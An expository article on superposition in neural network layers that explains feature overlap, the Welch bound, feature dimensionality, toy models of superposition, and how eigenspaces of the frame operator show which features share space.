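# Superposition and eigenspace overlap of features in neural network representations: what spectral measures show and where they stop

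## How features can share the dimensions of a layer

In superposition, a neural network represents features along overlapping directions from which a decoder can still read their values back. This allows a layer to represent more features than it has dimensions. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated superposition in small networks trained on artificial data. The idea has since shaped much of mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain what a network does from its internal activations and weights. Overlap makes that work harder because a researcher who measures or changes one feature may pick up or disturb others. Some tools for describing the overlap are spectral, meaning they start from the eigenvalues and eigenspaces of a matrix.

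### Activations, features and directions

A neural network processes its input in layers. A typical layer multiplies the numbers it receives by a matrix of learned weights, then applies a non-linear function to each result. A common choice is the ReLU, which keeps positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Each output position of the layer is a neuron, and the number at that position for a given input is the neuron's activation. A layer with m neurons turns each input into a vector h of m activations, which is a point in an m-dimensional activation space.

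A feature is a property of the input whose value the network represents, such as whether a text is in French or whether a picture contains a dog. Nobody has a fully satisfactory definition. Elhage and colleagues considered three: any function of the input, any property that people can understand, and any property that a sufficiently large network would reliably represent with a dedicated neuron. They wrote with the last one in mind but admitted that it is slightly circular. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) define a feature as a structure in activation space that predicts a concept and also has a causal effect on the model's behaviour. This is stricter because a property may be readable from the activations even if later layers don't use it.

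It helps to keep the property and the geometry apart. The feature is the property, and its feature direction is the vector w_i along which the network writes the feature's value f_i. With d features, the activation vector is

h = f_1 w_1 + f_2 w_2 + … + f_d w_d,

or h = Wf for short, where f lists the values and the columns of the m-by-d matrix W are the feature directions. The features themselves may be complicated functions of the input. Only the step from feature values to activations is linear.

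The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that real networks work this way. Early support came from word embeddings (vectors learned for single words), where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen". *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) separates a strong version, in which every feature has a linear direction, from a weak version, in which some do. One counterexample to the strong version is that some language models place the days of the week on a circle, which takes two dimensions. The weak version is almost impossible to refute, because finding a feature without a linear direction doesn't contradict it.

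Lee and colleagues therefore want anyone who claims linearity to name the model, layer, feature and data. The definition of the feature mattered, for example, in a network trained on records of the board game Othello. Researchers fitted linear probes, which are linear formulas that predict a property from the activations. The probes distinguished black pieces from white ones with only 62–75% accuracy, but accuracy reached 99% when the researchers redefined the feature as "my piece" versus "your piece".

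### Overlap and recovery

Two directions are orthogonal, or at right angles, when their inner product w_i·w_j (the sum of the products of their matching coordinates) is zero. A space of m dimensions can hold at most m mutually orthogonal directions. When the number of directions d exceeds m, some pair must overlap by at least a calculable amount.

The cost appears when someone tries to read a value back. The simplest readout of feature i takes the inner product of h with w_i. For directions of length one, this gives

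w_i·h = f_i + the sum, over every other feature j, of (w_i·w_j) f_j.

The sum is interference. Only features that are non-zero on the current input contribute to it, so sparsity matters a lot. Features are sparse when each is zero on most inputs, and most terms in the sum are then usually zero.

Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026) illustrate this with colours in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*. They store amounts of red, green and blue in a plane along three directions spaced 120 degrees apart. The three directions add up to zero, so adding equal amounts of all three colours doesn't move the point. A dark red with values (1/3, 0, 0) and a salmon with values (1, 2/3, 2/3) therefore share a point, and no decoder can separate them. But if at most two of the three colours are ever present, the same directions give each combination of amounts its own point.

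So overlap alone is a poor definition of superposition, and Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, give one with two parts. A set of features is in superposition if:

- **Interference:** every feature in the set has a non-zero inner product with at least one other feature in the set.
- **Recoverability:** a single decoder recovers every feature in the set to a stated tolerance ε.

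A decoder is any function that takes h and returns estimates of the feature values. Its score on feature i is R² = 1 − (mean squared error) / (variance of f_i), where the variance is the mean squared distance of f_i from its average. A score of 1 is perfect, and a score of 0 is no better than always guessing the average. The definition requires an R² of at least 1 − ε, so if ε is 0.05, the decoder must explain at least 95% of the variance. Because the score averages over inputs, a decoder may meet this threshold and still make large errors on rare inputs.

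### Why polysemantic neurons are not enough

A polysemantic neuron responds to several unrelated features. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) cites examples that Dreyer and colleagues found in ResNet50, an image classifier. One neuron fired strongly for lipstick and wild boars, and another for clock faces, tall ground-walking birds and combination locks. Superposition is a popular explanation. When a layer represents more features than it has neurons, some neurons have to help represent several features. But polysemantic neurons can also appear when features don't overlap.

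*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows this with two features in a plane. When the features are stored along (1, 0) and (0, 1), each neuron carries one feature. If both directions are rotated by 45 degrees, to (1, 1)/√2 and (−1, 1)/√2, the activation of neuron 1 becomes (f_1 − f_2)/√2 and that of neuron 2 becomes (f_1 + f_2)/√2. Both neurons now respond to both features, but the inner product of the two directions is still −1/2 + 1/2 = 0, and rotating back restores the original values exactly. The pair therefore does not meet the interference condition and is not in superposition.

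Rotating a representation changes the responses of individual neurons but preserves inner products. Whether the rotated code counts as a different representation depends on the purpose of the comparison. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) treats the linear representation hypothesis as a family of hypotheses, each with a different criterion for when two representations are the same.

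Barez and colleagues still class superposition in large language models as a hypothesis. They point out that polysemantic neurons also arise in networks with enough neurons. The number of polysemantic neurons is also uncertain, because some neurons flagged as polysemantic may simply track a word that has several meanings. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) reports that, in tests on such words, about 57% of the activating input pairs for flagged neurons shared a word form.

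### Two features on one line

The smallest case of superposition has two features and one dimension, and Shi and colleagues work it out in full. Each feature is independently on (1) with probability p and off (0) otherwise. Feature 1 has direction +1 and feature 2 has direction −1, so h = f_1 − f_2. The decoder estimates f_1 as ReLU(h) and f_2 as ReLU(−h).

| f_1, f_2 | Probability | h | Decoder's estimates |
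|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | (1 − p)² | 0 | 0, 0 |
| 1, 0 | p(1 − p) | 1 | 1, 0 |
| 0, 1 | p(1 − p) | −1 | 0, 1 |
| 1, 1 | p² | 0 | 0, 0 (both wrong) |

The decoder fails only when both features are on. Its mean squared error on each feature is therefore p². The variance of an on/off feature is p(1 − p), which gives

R² = 1 − p²/(p(1 − p)) = 1 − p/(1 − p).

At p = 0.1 the score is about 0.89, and at p = 0.01 it is about 0.99.

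A linear decoder does much worse. The best linear estimate of f_1 is p + h/2. Its error is (f_1 + f_2)/2 − p up to sign, which has a mean square of p(1 − p)/2, half the variance of f_1. So R² = 1/2 for every p, and greater sparsity does not help. A linear estimate has to change as much between h = −1 and h = 0 as between h = 0 and h = 1, but a good estimate of f_1 would be nearly the same at h = −1 and h = 0.

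Sharing the line gives a total squared error of 2p². Storing feature 1 exactly and reporting feature 2 as always off gives an error of p, so sharing is better whenever p is below 1/2. Reporting the dropped feature's average instead of zero lowers the error of this alternative to p(1 − p), and sharing is then better only when p is below 1/3. For sparse features, sharing has the lower error in both comparisons.

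The inner product of the two directions is −1 throughout the example, both at p = 0.01, where the ReLU decoder is nearly perfect, and at p = 1/2, where its R² is zero. The geometry alone therefore doesn't determine how well the decoder works. A linear probe's poor score also doesn't show that a feature is absent, because here the information is present and the probe is the wrong kind of decoder.

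Prieto and colleagues call a feature's superposition linear if some linear decoder meets the tolerance, and non-linear if only a non-linear decoder does. With ε = 0.05, the two features on the line are in non-linear superposition once p falls to about 0.048 or below.

Linear superposition is also easy to construct. The vectors w_1 = (1, 0) and w_2 = (0.6, 0.8) have inner product 0.6, so reading f_1 along w_1 would also pick up 0.6 times f_2. Reading along (1, −0.75) instead recovers f_1 exactly, because that vector is orthogonal to w_2 and has inner product one with w_1. Similarly, reading along (0, 1.25) recovers f_2. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, use a pair like this to show that the directions for reading and writing a feature can differ.

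Elhage and colleagues reserved the word "superposition" for cases in which the matrix of inner products has no inverse, which is always true when there are more features than dimensions. These two directions are in superposition under the two-part definition but not under theirs.

A linear decoder can exactly recover at most m independently varying features. With more features, its recovery is only approximate. Garg and colleagues calculate how wide the layer must be for one linear map to recover every combination of at most k active features to a fixed accuracy. The required width grows roughly as k², compared with roughly k for non-linear methods that search for a sparse explanation of h. Both widths are also multiplied by a factor that is only logarithmic in the number of features, so even linear readout allows a great many features.

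Correlated features can share dimensions even more easily. If their values always lie in an m-dimensional subspace (a line, plane or higher-dimensional equivalent through the origin), a linear decoder can recover all d features. Prieto and colleagues found a weaker form of this effect in a network trained to compress lists of words from Wikipedia text. "December" and "Christmas" tend to occur together, and the overlap between their directions helped to reconstruct both words.

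### Eigenspaces, projection and covariance

An eigenvector of a matrix is a non-zero vector that the matrix multiplies by a number, called its eigenvalue. For example, the matrix A with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2) sends (1, 1) to (3, 3) and leaves (1, −1) unchanged, so its eigenvalues are 3 and 1. The set of a matrix's eigenvalues is its spectrum. An eigenspace contains all the eigenvectors with the same eigenvalue, plus the zero vector. The eigenspaces of A are the line through (1, 1) and the line through (1, −1). They are orthogonal, as the eigenspaces of a symmetric matrix always are.

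Projecting a vector onto a subspace gives the point in that subspace nearest to the vector. The vector (3, 1) projects to (2, 2) on the first line and to (1, −1) on the second, and the two projections add up to (3, 1). Multiplying (3, 1) by A scales the first projection by 3 and leaves the second unchanged, which gives 3 × (2, 2) + 1 × (1, −1) = (7, 5). The squared lengths of the projections are 8 and 2, out of a total of 10, so 80% of the squared length of (3, 1) lies in the eigenspace with eigenvalue 3 and 20% in the other. If (3, 1) were a feature direction, these shares would describe how the feature is divided between the two eigenspaces.

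An eigenspace can be larger than a line. The 2×2 matrix with 2s on the diagonal and 0s elsewhere doubles every vector in the plane, so the whole plane is a single eigenspace. It contains both (1, 0) and (0, 1), which are orthogonal, so two features can share an eigenspace without overlapping. Features that lie in different eigenspaces of a symmetric matrix are always orthogonal.

The covariance of two quantities is the average, over inputs, of the product of their deviations from their means. It is positive when they tend to rise together and zero when they vary independently. A covariance matrix contains the covariance of every pair of neurons, with each neuron's variance on the diagonal. Its eigenvectors are directions along which the activations' components are uncorrelated with each other.

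Inner products describe features one pair at a time. In *Spectral Superposition*, Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) propose using eigenspaces to describe the arrangement of all the features at once. They hope in particular to preserve sharing that reflects a real relation, such as the cyclic order of the days of the week. Other sharing is incidental. For example, a network can use the same dimensions for marine biology and abstract algebra because they almost never appear in the same text.

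In the example of two features on a line, the features' directions do not depend on p, so we cannot calculate from W alone how often both features are on together. The variance of h, 2p(1 − p), does change with p, but it does not show that h represents two features. What can a researcher learn from the spectrum of a matrix about which features share space?

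## How much feature directions must overlap

The Gram matrix G = WᵀW contains all the inner products between feature directions. Its entry in row i and column j is w_i·w_j, so the diagonal entries are the squared lengths of the directions and the other entries are their overlaps. For the three colour directions at 120 degrees, G has 1s on the diagonal and −1/2 everywhere else. When there are more features than dimensions, the eigenvalues of G set a minimum on the overlap.

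### The smallest possible total

Suppose that every direction has length one. Squaring the inner products and adding them over all ordered pairs of different features gives the total squared overlap, which counts each pair twice. Its minimum follows from four facts:

- The eigenvalues of G add up to d, because the eigenvalues of a matrix add up to the sum of its diagonal, and the diagonal of G is d ones.
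- At most m of the eigenvalues are non-zero, because the directions span at most m dimensions.
- The squares of the eigenvalues add up to the same total as the squares of all the entries, as they do for any symmetric matrix.
- The squared sum of m numbers is at most m times the sum of their squares. This is a case of the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality.

The squared eigenvalues therefore add up to at least d²/m, and so do the squared entries. The diagonal accounts for d of this, which leaves

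total squared overlap ≥ d²/m − d = d(d − m)/m.

The two sides are equal only when all m eigenvalues equal d/m. The frame operator F = WWᵀ, an m-by-m matrix, has the same non-zero eigenvalues as G, so in this case F multiplies every vector by d/m. Directions form a tight frame when their frame operator multiplies every vector in the space they span by the same number. A tight frame covers that space evenly, in the sense that the sum of a unit vector's squared inner products with all the directions is the same for every unit vector in the space.

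For five directions in a plane, the minimum sum of squared inner products is 5 × 3/2 = 7.5. Directions pointing to the corners of a regular pentagon reach this minimum. Each direction has two neighbours at 72 degrees, with inner product 0.309, and two more distant directions at 144 degrees, with inner product −0.809. The squares of these four inner products add up to 1.5, so the total over all five directions is 7.5.

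Other arrangements reach the same minimum. Three directions at 120 degrees form a tight frame, and so do two directions at right angles. All five together also form a tight frame, with a total squared overlap of 7.5. But one of the three can point in the same direction as one of the two, and then no decoder could tell those two features apart, even though the total squared overlap is at its minimum.

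### The worst pair

Dividing the minimum total by the number of ordered pairs, d(d − 1), gives the smallest possible average. The largest squared overlap can't be below the average, so some pair must satisfy

|w_i·w_j| ≥ √[(d − m) / (m(d − 1))].

This is the Welch bound. Ivanitskiy and colleagues point out that only equiangular tight frames meet it exactly. These are tight frames of unit vectors in which every pair has the same inner product up to sign. The three colour directions are an example, and their bound is √(1/4) = 1/2.

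Such frames can contain at most m(m + 1)/2 directions, which is three in a plane, so five directions there can't meet their Welch bound of 0.61. The pentagon's largest overlap is 0.81, and no other arrangement improves on it, because among any five lines through a point in a plane, two are at most 36 degrees apart.

Directions can overlap much less in larger spaces. For 16,384 directions in 768 dimensions, the Welch bound is √[15,616 / (768 × 16,383)], or about 0.035. The inner product of two unit directions is the cosine of the angle between them, so the most-overlapping pair must have a cosine of at least 0.035 in absolute value, which corresponds to an angle of about 88 degrees. Two random directions in 768 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 1/√768, or 0.036, which is close to the bound, but the largest overlaps are well above it. Among about 134 million random pairs, a few will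 reach a cosine of around 0.2 by chance.

The bound also hardly changes as the number of features grows. With m fixed, it rises towards a limit of 1/√m. Elhage and colleagues cite the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, which implies that the number of directions whose pairwise cosines all stay below a fixed tolerance can grow exponentially with m.

### Random directions are already near the minimum

In *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic*, Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026) tested whether low overlap in a trained network is a sign that training has found an efficient arrangement. They gave each feature its best linear readout, scaled so that the feature's own value came through at full strength, and averaged the squared contributions from all the other features. This average can't fall below (d − m)/(m(d − 1)), the same minimum as before. Their score is the average divided by this minimum, so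 the best possible score is 1.

Seven sets of random directions scored between 1.0000 and 1.0005 with the best readouts. If the feature directions themselves are used as the readouts instead, as in the plain Gram matrix, random directions in the 768-dimensional example average about 5% above the minimum.

Borobia and colleagues then scored 40 matrices from released models. Twenty-four came from sparse autoencoders, which are trained to rebuild activations from a few entries in a large learned dictionary of directions, and 16 were weight matrices from a language model. All 40 scored worse than the same number of random directions in the same dimension, with ratios from 1.0055 to 1.2018.

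The excess seems to come from what the language model has learned. The research group EleutherAI trained sparse autoencoders the same way on a small language model and on a copy with random weights. In all ten layers, the autoencoders for the random copy scored closer to the minimum than those for the trained model, with scores between 1.0038 and 1.0065. This comparison covers only one pair of models. The score also counts directions that an autoencoder never uses, so two autoencoders that behave identically can score differently.

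A perfect score does not guarantee a useful arrangement either. The ratio is exactly 1 whenever the best readouts recover all features equally well. Several identical copies of one set of orthogonal directions meet this condition, although no decoder can tell a feature from its copies. Overlap close to the minimum is therefore poor evidence of learned structure, and a claim of such structure needs at least a comparison with random directions.

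### A fraction of a dimension for each feature

Totals and averages describe the whole set of directions. To describe one feature, Elhage and colleagues defined its feature dimensionality as

D_i = |w_i|⁴ / Σ_j (w_i·w_j)².

The sum runs over all features, including i itself. A feature orthogonal to every other feature has D_i = 1, or a whole dimension to itself. Each of two opposite features has 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2, and each of the colour directions has 1/(1 + 1/4 + 1/4) = 2/3. A feature whose direction has length zero gets the value 0. Unlike the bounds above, the definition doesn't require directions of length one.

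Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, call the same quantity capacity. They prove that its values add up to at most the rank of W. This rank is the number of dimensions the feature directions span, so it can't exceed m.

One way to see why is to interpret D_i geometrically. Row i of the Gram matrix is a vector in a d-dimensional space with one axis per feature. Its component along axis i is |w_i|², and its squared length is Σ_j (w_i·w_j)². Dividing the square of that component by the squared length gives D_i, so D_i is the squared cosine of the angle between row i and axis i.

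The rows of W span a subspace whose dimension is the rank of W. Among vectors in this subspace, the projection of the unit vector along axis i makes the smallest angle with that axis, so D_i is at most the squared length of this projection. The squared lengths for all d axes add up to the dimension of the subspace.

The dimensionalities of the pentagon's five features sum to 5 × 2/5 = 2, the maximum in a plane. The directions (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) from the previous section each have a dimensionality of 1/1.36, or about 0.74, so their sum is only about 1.47. These two features overlap even though the plane has room for both at right angles.

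Scherlis and colleagues also found the condition for features to use the full allowance of m dimensions. The features must fall into blocks that are orthogonal to one another, and each block must be a tight frame in its own subspace. The m dimensions can then be divided among the features in any way that gives no feature more than one. Which division a network adopts depends on its training.

### Toy models that learn to overlap

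Elhage and colleagues studied that choice in networks small enough to inspect completely. They generated artificial inputs in which each feature was zero with probability S and otherwise took a random value between 0 and 1. The network compressed the d feature values into m activations, h = Wf, and then tried to rebuild them as ReLU(Wᵀh + b), where b is a learned list of constants, one for each feature. Training adjusted W and b to reduce the loss

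L = Σ_i I_i (f_i − f̂_i)², summed over inputs,

where f̂_i is the rebuilt value and I_i is the importance that the experimenters assigned to feature i. The rebuilt values equal ReLU(Gf + b), so the directions affect the loss only through their Gram matrix.

The network kept more features when its inputs were sparser. With five features of unequal importance and two dimensions, a network trained on dense inputs gave the two most important features a dimension each and ignored the others. When each feature was zero on 80% of inputs, the network kept four features, arranged as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, with their directions forming a pentagon. A version without the final ReLU kept only the most important features, one per dimension, at every level of sparsity.

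The ReLU can remove some interference. When only feature j is active, every other output i receives (w_i·w_j) f_j, which should have been zero. If the inner product is negative, the ReLU sets the output to zero and there is no error. If it is positive but small, a negative constant in b can cancel it, though this also reduces the output of feature i when that feature is active. The sparser the features, the more of the loss comes from inputs with a single active feature. Elhage and colleagues compare the resulting task to the Thomson problem in physics, the problem of finding how electrons that repel each other settle on the surface of a sphere.

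Their best-known experiment used 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions. They trained networks at many levels of sparsity and plotted the dimensionality of every feature. The values clustered at a few fractions, and each fraction matched a regular arrangement:

| Arrangement | Features | Dimensions | Dimensionality of each feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opposite pair | 2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Triangle | 3 | 2 | 2/3 |
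| Tetrahedron | 4 | 3 | 3/4 |
| Pentagon | 5 | 2 | 2/5 |
| Square antiprism (a cube with one face twisted) | 8 | 3 | 3/8 |

These small shapes lay in mutually orthogonal subspaces of the networks' 30 dimensions, so features in different shapes did not overlap. Scherlis and colleagues later derived this block structure.

Elhage and colleagues varied how often one feature in a pentagon was active. When it was active more often, the other four features moved away from it. When it was active less often, they moved closer, until the pentagon collapsed into two opposite pairs and the network stopped representing the rare feature. The change was abrupt because the network switched arrangements once the two pairs had a lower loss than the pentagon.

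Elhage and colleagues suspected that the shapes were "too elegant to be true" and at least partly peculiar to their model. Scherlis and colleagues' toy model supports that suspicion. It had to compute a weighted sum of squared features with fewer neurons than features, and it produced one large block of overlapping features instead of many small shapes. This difference affects interpretation because a large block mixes many features in every neuron, whereas with small blocks one can choose axes along which each neuron mixes only a few.

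The second model, which Scherlis and colleagues solved exactly, confirmed the role of sparsity. Whether features share dimensions depends on their kurtosis, a measure of how much a variable's spread comes from rare, large values. A normal distribution has a kurtosis of 3. At or below 3, each feature gets a whole dimension or nothing. Above 3, moderately important features share dimensions, while the most important still get their own and the least important get none. For a feature that is active with probability p, and then equally likely to take any value in a range centred on zero, the kurtosis is 9/(5p), so such features can share dimensions once p falls below 0.6. The threshold is specific to this task and loss.

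### From a few features to thousands

Regular shapes are a less useful description when thousands of features share a layer. Guo, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Emergent Phases of Superposition*, trained Elhage and colleagues' model on 10,000 features, about 50 of which were active on a typical input. All the features were equally important and equally frequent, but in narrow layers they split into two groups, one with directions of substantial length and the other with directions of almost zero length. In wider layers, more features joined the first group, until all 10,000 had directions of nearly equal length.

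Guo and colleagues call these two phases partial and full representation. Both involve superposition, because even the narrow layers represented more features than they had dimensions.

The transition occurs where the loss from dropping a feature balances the loss from keeping it. Dropping a feature adds the same loss at any layer width, while keeping it adds interference, which shrinks as the layer widens. Guo and colleagues estimated the interference among r kept features in a layer of width m using the minimum average squared overlap, (r − m)/(m(r − 1)). The two losses balance at a width of roughly E log(d/E), where d is the number of features and E is the average number active. For their 10,000 features, that is 50 × log(200), or about 265, times a constant that the estimate doesn't determine.

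The loss depends only weakly on m well below this width and falls as 1/m well above it. If some features are more frequent than others, the rarest are represented last, so representing every feature requires a wider layer. The theory treats interference as Gaussian noise, which leaves out the fine structure of how the features are arranged, but its predictions closely matched the trained networks.

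*Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) had already reported the 1/m pattern. It trained toy models with different amounts of weight decay to control how many features each model kept. When a model kept only the most frequent features, the loss depended on how often the dropped ones occurred. When a model kept them all, the loss fell roughly as 1/m for a wide range of feature frequencies. The features with the longest vectors had average squared overlaps close to the minimum.

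Liu and colleagues then looked for the same pattern in real language models from the OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia families, with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They treated each token (a word or part of a word in the model's vocabulary) as a feature and took its direction from the language-model head, the final matrix that converts activations into a score for every token. After scaling these directions to length one, they found that the mean squared overlap fell roughly as 1/m. The width-dependent part of the models' loss fell as 1/m^(0.91 ± 0.04).

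Random directions also have a mean squared overlap of 1/m, so the measured overlap doesn't show that training arranged the token directions in any special way. It does rule out some arrangements, such as all the directions sharing a large common component, which would make the overlap level off in wider models.

The exponent for the loss is more interesting, but wider models usually have more layers too, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that processing in those layers contributes to the loss. Shi and colleagues note that the measurements concern the language-model head and don't identify what drives the loss in the rest of the network. They suggest testing more directly whether interference predicts how the loss changes when the width or the feature statistics change.

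### What a pairwise table leaves out

The full Gram matrix determines how the directions are arranged, up to a rotation or reflection of the whole set. But each entry describes only two features, and the joint arrangement is hard to see from the entries or the usual summaries of them.

Six features with directions of length one can be arranged in two ways so that each has an inner product of −1/2 with exactly two others and zero with the rest. They can form two separate triangles in orthogonal planes, or a single ring in which each feature overlaps only with its two neighbours. Every pairwise summary is the same for both arrangements. The worst overlap is 1/2, the total squared overlap is 3, and every feature has a dimensionality of 2/3.

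The triangles fit into four dimensions, but the ring needs five. As with the three colours, equal amounts of all three features in a triangle cancel out, while the ring's features cancel out only when all six are active in equal amounts. If feature values are never negative, a suitable decoder can recover any combination of up to five active features from the ring.

The eigenvalues of G differ between the two arrangements. They are 1.5, 1.5, 1.5, 1.5, 0 and 0 for the triangles, and 2, 1.5, 1.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 0 for the ring.

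## Which features share an eigenspace: the frame operator

The eigenvalues of the Gram matrix differ between two triangles and a ring, but they don't show which parts of the space each feature occupies. Ivanov and colleagues determine this with the frame operator, F = WWᵀ. Because F is m-by-m, its eigenspaces are subspaces of the activation space, so a researcher can measure how much of each feature direction lies in each eigenspace.

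### How F relates to the Gram matrix

Multiplying a vector v by F gives the sum of (w_i·v) w_i over all features. If v has length one, then

v·Fv = Σ_i (w_i·v)²,

which measures how heavily the features together use the direction v. For a unit vector in an eigenspace, this total equals the eigenvalue. A large eigenvalue therefore marks a crowded part of the activation space, and an eigenvalue of 0 marks a part that no feature uses.

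Renumbering the features shuffles the rows and columns of G, which can hide a pattern of separate blocks. It doesn't change F, because F is a sum over the features and the order of the terms doesn't matter. Rotating the activation space leaves G unchanged but rotates the eigenspaces of F. Neither change affects the non-zero eigenvalues.

The two matrices share those eigenvalues for a simple reason. Suppose that u is a list of d numbers with Gu = λu, where λ is not zero. Then

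F(Wu) = W(WᵀW)u = W(Gu) = λ(Wu),

so Wu is an eigenvector of F with the same eigenvalue. Ivanov and colleagues call this correspondence the spectral bridge. It pairs each eigenspace of G that has a non-zero eigenvalue with an eigenspace of F of the same dimension.

### The spectral measure of a feature

Let p_ie be the share of feature i's squared length that lies in eigenspace e of F. These shares, together with the eigenvalues λ_e, form the feature's spectral measure. A feature is localised if it lies entirely in one eigenspace, and delocalised if it has shares in many.

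The average eigenvalue, weighted by these shares, is κ_i = Σ_e p_ie λ_e. It gives another formula for feature dimensionality:

D_i = |w_i|² / κ_i.

This follows from the definition. The denominator of D_i is Σ_j (w_i·w_j)², which equals w_i·Fw_i. Splitting w_i into its projections onto the eigenspaces of F turns this into |w_i|² κ_i. A feature therefore has low dimensionality if its vector is short or lies in crowded parts of the space.

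Ivanov and colleagues illustrate the method with five features in three dimensions. Rock, paper and scissors form a triangle in a plane, and heads and tails point in opposite directions along the remaining axis:

- rock = (1/2, √3/2, 0)
- paper = (1/2, −√3/2, 0)
- scissors = (−1, 0, 0)
- heads = (0, 0, 1)
- tails = (0, 0, −1)

Adding the five contributions gives a diagonal matrix F with entries 3/2, 3/2 and 2. The plane of the hand game is one eigenspace, with eigenvalue 3/2, and the axis of the coin is the other, with eigenvalue 2. Every feature is localised. Each hand gesture has a dimensionality of 1/(3/2) = 2/3, and each side of the coin has 1/2. The total is 3 × 2/3 + 2 × 1/2 = 3, which equals the number of dimensions.

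For comparison, the directions (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) from earlier sections are both delocalised. Their frame operator has eigenvalues 1.6 and 0.4, and each feature has 80% of its squared length in the eigenspace with eigenvalue 1.6 and 20% in the other. The average eigenvalue, weighted by these shares, is 0.8 × 1.6 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 1.36, which again gives a dimensionality of 1/1.36, or about 0.74.

### Why full use of the dimensions localises every feature

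Ivanov and colleagues prove that if the total dimensionality reaches its upper limit, the rank of W, every feature with a non-zero direction is localised. They call this condition capacity saturation. Their proof compares D_i with a second quantity, the feature's leverage:

ℓ_i = |w_i|² × Σ_e p_ie / λ_e.

Leverage uses the average of 1/λ, while D_i uses one divided by the average of λ.

The leverages add up to the rank. Suppose an eigenspace has non-zero eigenvalue λ and k dimensions, and pick k orthogonal unit vectors in it. For each of these vectors, the squared inner products with all the features add up to λ, so the features' projections onto the eigenspace have a total squared length of kλ. Dividing by λ gives k, and adding up k over all the eigenspaces with non-zero eigenvalues gives the rank.

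No feature's dimensionality can exceed its leverage, because the ratio between them is

ℓ_i / D_i = (average of λ) × (average of 1/λ) = 1 + Σ p_ie p_if (λ_e − λ_f)² / (λ_e λ_f),

where the last sum runs over pairs of different eigenspaces e and f. None of its terms is negative. They are all zero only if the feature has no share in two different eigenspaces, which means that it is localised. For (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) the ratio is 1 + 0.8 × 0.2 × 1.2²/0.64 = 1.36. Each of these features has a leverage of 1 and a dimensionality of only 0.74.

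If the dimensionalities add up to the rank, they have the same total as the leverages. Since no D_i exceeds its ℓ_i, each D_i must equal its ℓ_i, so every ratio is 1 and every feature is localised.

The orthogonal tight frames that Scherlis and colleagues derived for full use of the dimensions already imply this theorem. Ivanov and colleagues add a measure for each feature that remains defined when the total falls short, and they give the exact shortfall as the sum of the differences ℓ_i − D_i.

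The tight frames follow from localisation. When features are grouped by eigenvalue, those in different groups are orthogonal, so for any vector v in the span of one group, the other groups contribute nothing to Fv. Fv = λv therefore comes entirely from the group's own features, which is the condition for a tight frame. Within a group, D_i = |w_i|²/λ, so a feature's dimensionality is proportional to the squared length of its direction. If all the directions have length one, each feature's dimensionality is the number of dimensions the group spans divided by the number of features in the group.

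### Identifying the shape of a group

A tight frame can take many shapes. Ivanov and colleagues identify them using association schemes, a tool from combinatorics for describing symmetrical arrangements. A scheme sorts pairs of items into classes. For the corners of a pentagon, the classes are a corner paired with itself, two neighbouring corners, and two corners two steps apart. The sorting must be regular so that, for example, every pair of neighbouring corners has the same number of other corners that are next to one of them and two steps from the other.

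Each scheme divides the space of feature values into fixed orthogonal subspaces called strata. Any matrix whose entries depend only on the class of a pair multiplies all the vectors in a stratum by the same number. Ivanov and colleagues proved that a group of features fits a scheme exactly when the group's Gram matrix does this on each of the scheme's strata. For example, the triangle's Gram matrix multiplies any list of three equal values by 0 and any list of three values that add up to zero by 3/2. The same pattern, with a different number in place of 3/2, identifies a tetrahedron and its higher-dimensional analogues.

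The eigenvalues alone don't determine the shape. The Gram matrix of a tight frame with more features than dimensions has only two eigenvalues, 0 and λ. Ivanov and colleagues point out that a cube and a square antiprism both have eight features in three dimensions, each with a dimensionality of 3/8. Twisting the top face of the cube by any angle leaves F equal to 8/3 times the identity.

Twisting the cube's top face by 45 degrees to form an antiprism changes the overlaps and therefore the errors of a toy model. Suppose one feature is active with value 1 and the decoder applies a ReLU to the inner products, with no added constants. The squared errors on the other seven features then sum to 0.33 for the cube and 0.26 for the antiprism. This difference may help explain why training produces antiprisms and not cubes. It comes from the positive overlaps, which cannot be determined from F.

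Telling the two shapes apart requires the eigenspaces of G as well as its eigenvalues. For a tight frame, G is λ times the projection onto one eigenspace, so its eigenspaces contain the same information as the table of inner products. Identifying the shape therefore still requires using the Gram matrix and matching numbered features to the shape's corners.

### The 3,200 training runs

The theorem applies to trained networks only if they use their full capacity. Ivanov and colleagues tested whether they do by training Elhage and colleagues' toy model 3,200 times with 1,024 equally important features. They used 32 widths from 16 to 512 dimensions, 50 levels of sparsity from 0 to 0.99, and two random starts for each combination. The total dimensionality was close to m across the runs.

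They also computed the spectral measure of all 3,276,800 features. For each cluster of features, they averaged each feature's largest share in any one eigenspace and checked whether dimensionality rose linearly with squared length, with a slope of 1/λ. Features were more tightly localised at low sparsity, while at high sparsity they had shares in more eigenspaces and a few were broadly delocalised.

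Because D_i = |w_i|²/κ_i holds for any matrix, localised features with the same eigenvalue must lie on the straight line. The fit is therefore a second way of checking localisation, not separate evidence for the theory.

Ivanov and colleagues describe the deviations at high sparsity as slight. W kept its full rank in these runs, so the missing dimensionality came from delocalised features and not from unused dimensions. Ivanov and colleagues also prove that a small shortfall limits delocalisation. If the total dimensionality reaches 99% of the rank, the features whose dimensionality is at least 10% below their leverage hold at most 10% of the total leverage. These could be more than 10% of the features, because many short feature vectors can have little leverage in total.

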